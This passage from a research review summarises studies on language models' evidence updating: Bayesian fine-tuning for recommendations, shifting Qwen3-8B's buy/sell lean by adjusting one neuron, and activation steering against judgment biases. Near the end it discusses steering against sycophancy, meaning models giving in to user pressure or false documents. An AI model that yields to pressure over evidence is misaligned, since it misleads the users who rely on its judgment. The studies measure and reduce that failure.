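| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The untrained models barely learned from the extra rounds, and asking them to reason step by step didn't help. The Bayesian program's accuracy rose from 58% to 81%. Training on its guesses probably worked better than training on correct answers because a model could derive the guesses from the conversation. A correct recommendation in the first round depends on information about the user that the model hasn't yet received.

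The training carried over to other tasks. In a simulated online shop with real products, Gemma's accuracy was 54% without this training, 61% after training on correct flights and 73% after training on Bayesian guesses. With 500 human users, the trained models improved from round to round, while the untrained models didn't. The untrained models started well, though, because most people prefer cheap flights and the models' existing assumptions were often right.

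*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the trained Gemma works like the Bayesian program. Gemma made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Changing the order of the evidence did not significantly affect either version, though order did matter in many of the experiments with passages and arguments.

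The researchers could also read estimates of the user's preferences from the model's internal activity. When they replaced these estimates with different preferences, the Bayesian-trained model's recommendations usually changed to match, while the other model's hardly did. They then fed each model's estimates into an exact calculation of the best flight. This raised the Bayesian-trained model's agreement with the program by only 2 points, so its remaining errors came mostly from imperfect estimates rather than from how it used them.

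This training addresses models that learn too little from evidence. It doesn't address models that give in to bad arguments, because the simulated users in the training data always chose according to their real preferences. The program also started without any opinion about the user, and neither study tested whether a model trained this way would weigh mixed evidence better when it already favours one side.

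### Adjusting a single neuron

Park and colleagues changed a model's lean towards buying or selling shares by adjusting one neuron, which is one of the many thousands of numbers each layer computes for every token. To find candidates, they first calculated how much a small change in each neuron would affect the difference between the model's scores for "buy" and "sell", then kept the neurons with the largest effects.

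Next they divided the 427 companies into two groups. On the first group, they added a constant to a candidate neuron at every token and recorded how often the model bought when the evidence was balanced:

new activity = original activity + Δ

The researchers tried different values of Δ to find the amount needed to reach each of several target scores, from mostly selling to mostly buying. They then used the same amounts on the second group and chose the neuron whose scores came closest to the targets. In Qwen3-8B, this was neuron 4099 in layer 23, with a typical error of 0.038 on a scale from −1 to 1. Several other neurons did nearly as well, so this neuron was a convenient way to control the model's preference, not the only place where it was stored.

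The adjustment nearly eliminated the average lean in the models that had one. It brought Qwen3-8B's score to −0.010 and Llama 4 Scout's to −0.026, and changed about 30% of each model's decisions. Gemma-4-12B and Mistral Small were already neutral.

To test whether the adjustment also changed how the models responded to evidence, the researchers varied the mix of buy and sell arguments and fitted the same curve as before. The balance point moved to about zero, but the slope hardly changed, from 1.81 to 1.98 for Qwen3-8B and from 2.08 to 1.99 for Llama 4 Scout. The fitted curves imply the following rates of siding with the majority when three of four arguments agree.

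| Model | Majority to sell, before → after | Majority to buy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64% → 89% | 96% → 87% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68% → 89% | 97% → 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 81% → 83% | 84% → 83% |

The adjusted models followed counter-evidence much more often because they no longer initially favoured buying, and they followed arguments for buying somewhat less often. So the intervention mainly changed their starting preference and barely changed their sensitivity to the balance of evidence. However, every prompt again contained four arguments, so a change in how much weight the models gave each side could produce the same shift.

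Another experiment suggests that the neuron affects which evidence the model looks for, as well as its final choice. Qwen3-8B had to search a company's latest earnings call, open four passages and write a recommendation. With the neuron set so that the model's decisions in this task were neutral, the emphasis on bad news rose by 88% in its searches, 41% in the passages it opened and 74% in what it used from them. The model's original lean had apparently skewed its search for evidence, a form of confirmation bias.

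The adjustment had small side effects. On seven tests of general and financial ability, the largest drop was 1.6 points, and no drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The adjustment also remained effective in prompts of up to 16,000 tokens, while an instruction to be pessimistic gradually lost its effect.

But a model that is neutral on average can still have strong preferences for particular companies or industries, which the neuron doesn't target. The right setting also depends on the task. Qwen3-8B needed an adjustment three times larger for the earnings calls than for the invented arguments. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside users of most commercial models don't have.

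### Steering other behaviour

Researchers more often steer a model by changing many neurons at once. Huang and colleagues recorded Llama's and Qwen's internal activity under prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that discouraged it, then subtracted the average difference from each model's activity as it ran. This reduced biased responses by 26 to 32%. Llama's other abilities were almost unaffected, but Qwen's scores on 25 tests fell by an average of 19 points when the researchers steered it away from judgment biases.

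In a control experiment, random changes to the models' activity also reduced bias, and changes along the directions the researchers had identified did only 1.6% better. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from disturbing the models' activity, whatever the direction.

*Room to Reconsider* found that steering against sycophancy can also make a model worse at correcting itself, and that the strength of this side effect depends on how long the model's reply is allowed to be. He, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*. Their method asks the model which parts of a prompt are user pressure and which are relevant information, then reduces its attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. They test it with correct and incorrect pressure, and with information that agrees or conflicts with the model's answer.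 However, a false but well-written document would still count as information, so extra attention to it could make the model more likely to give up a right answer.
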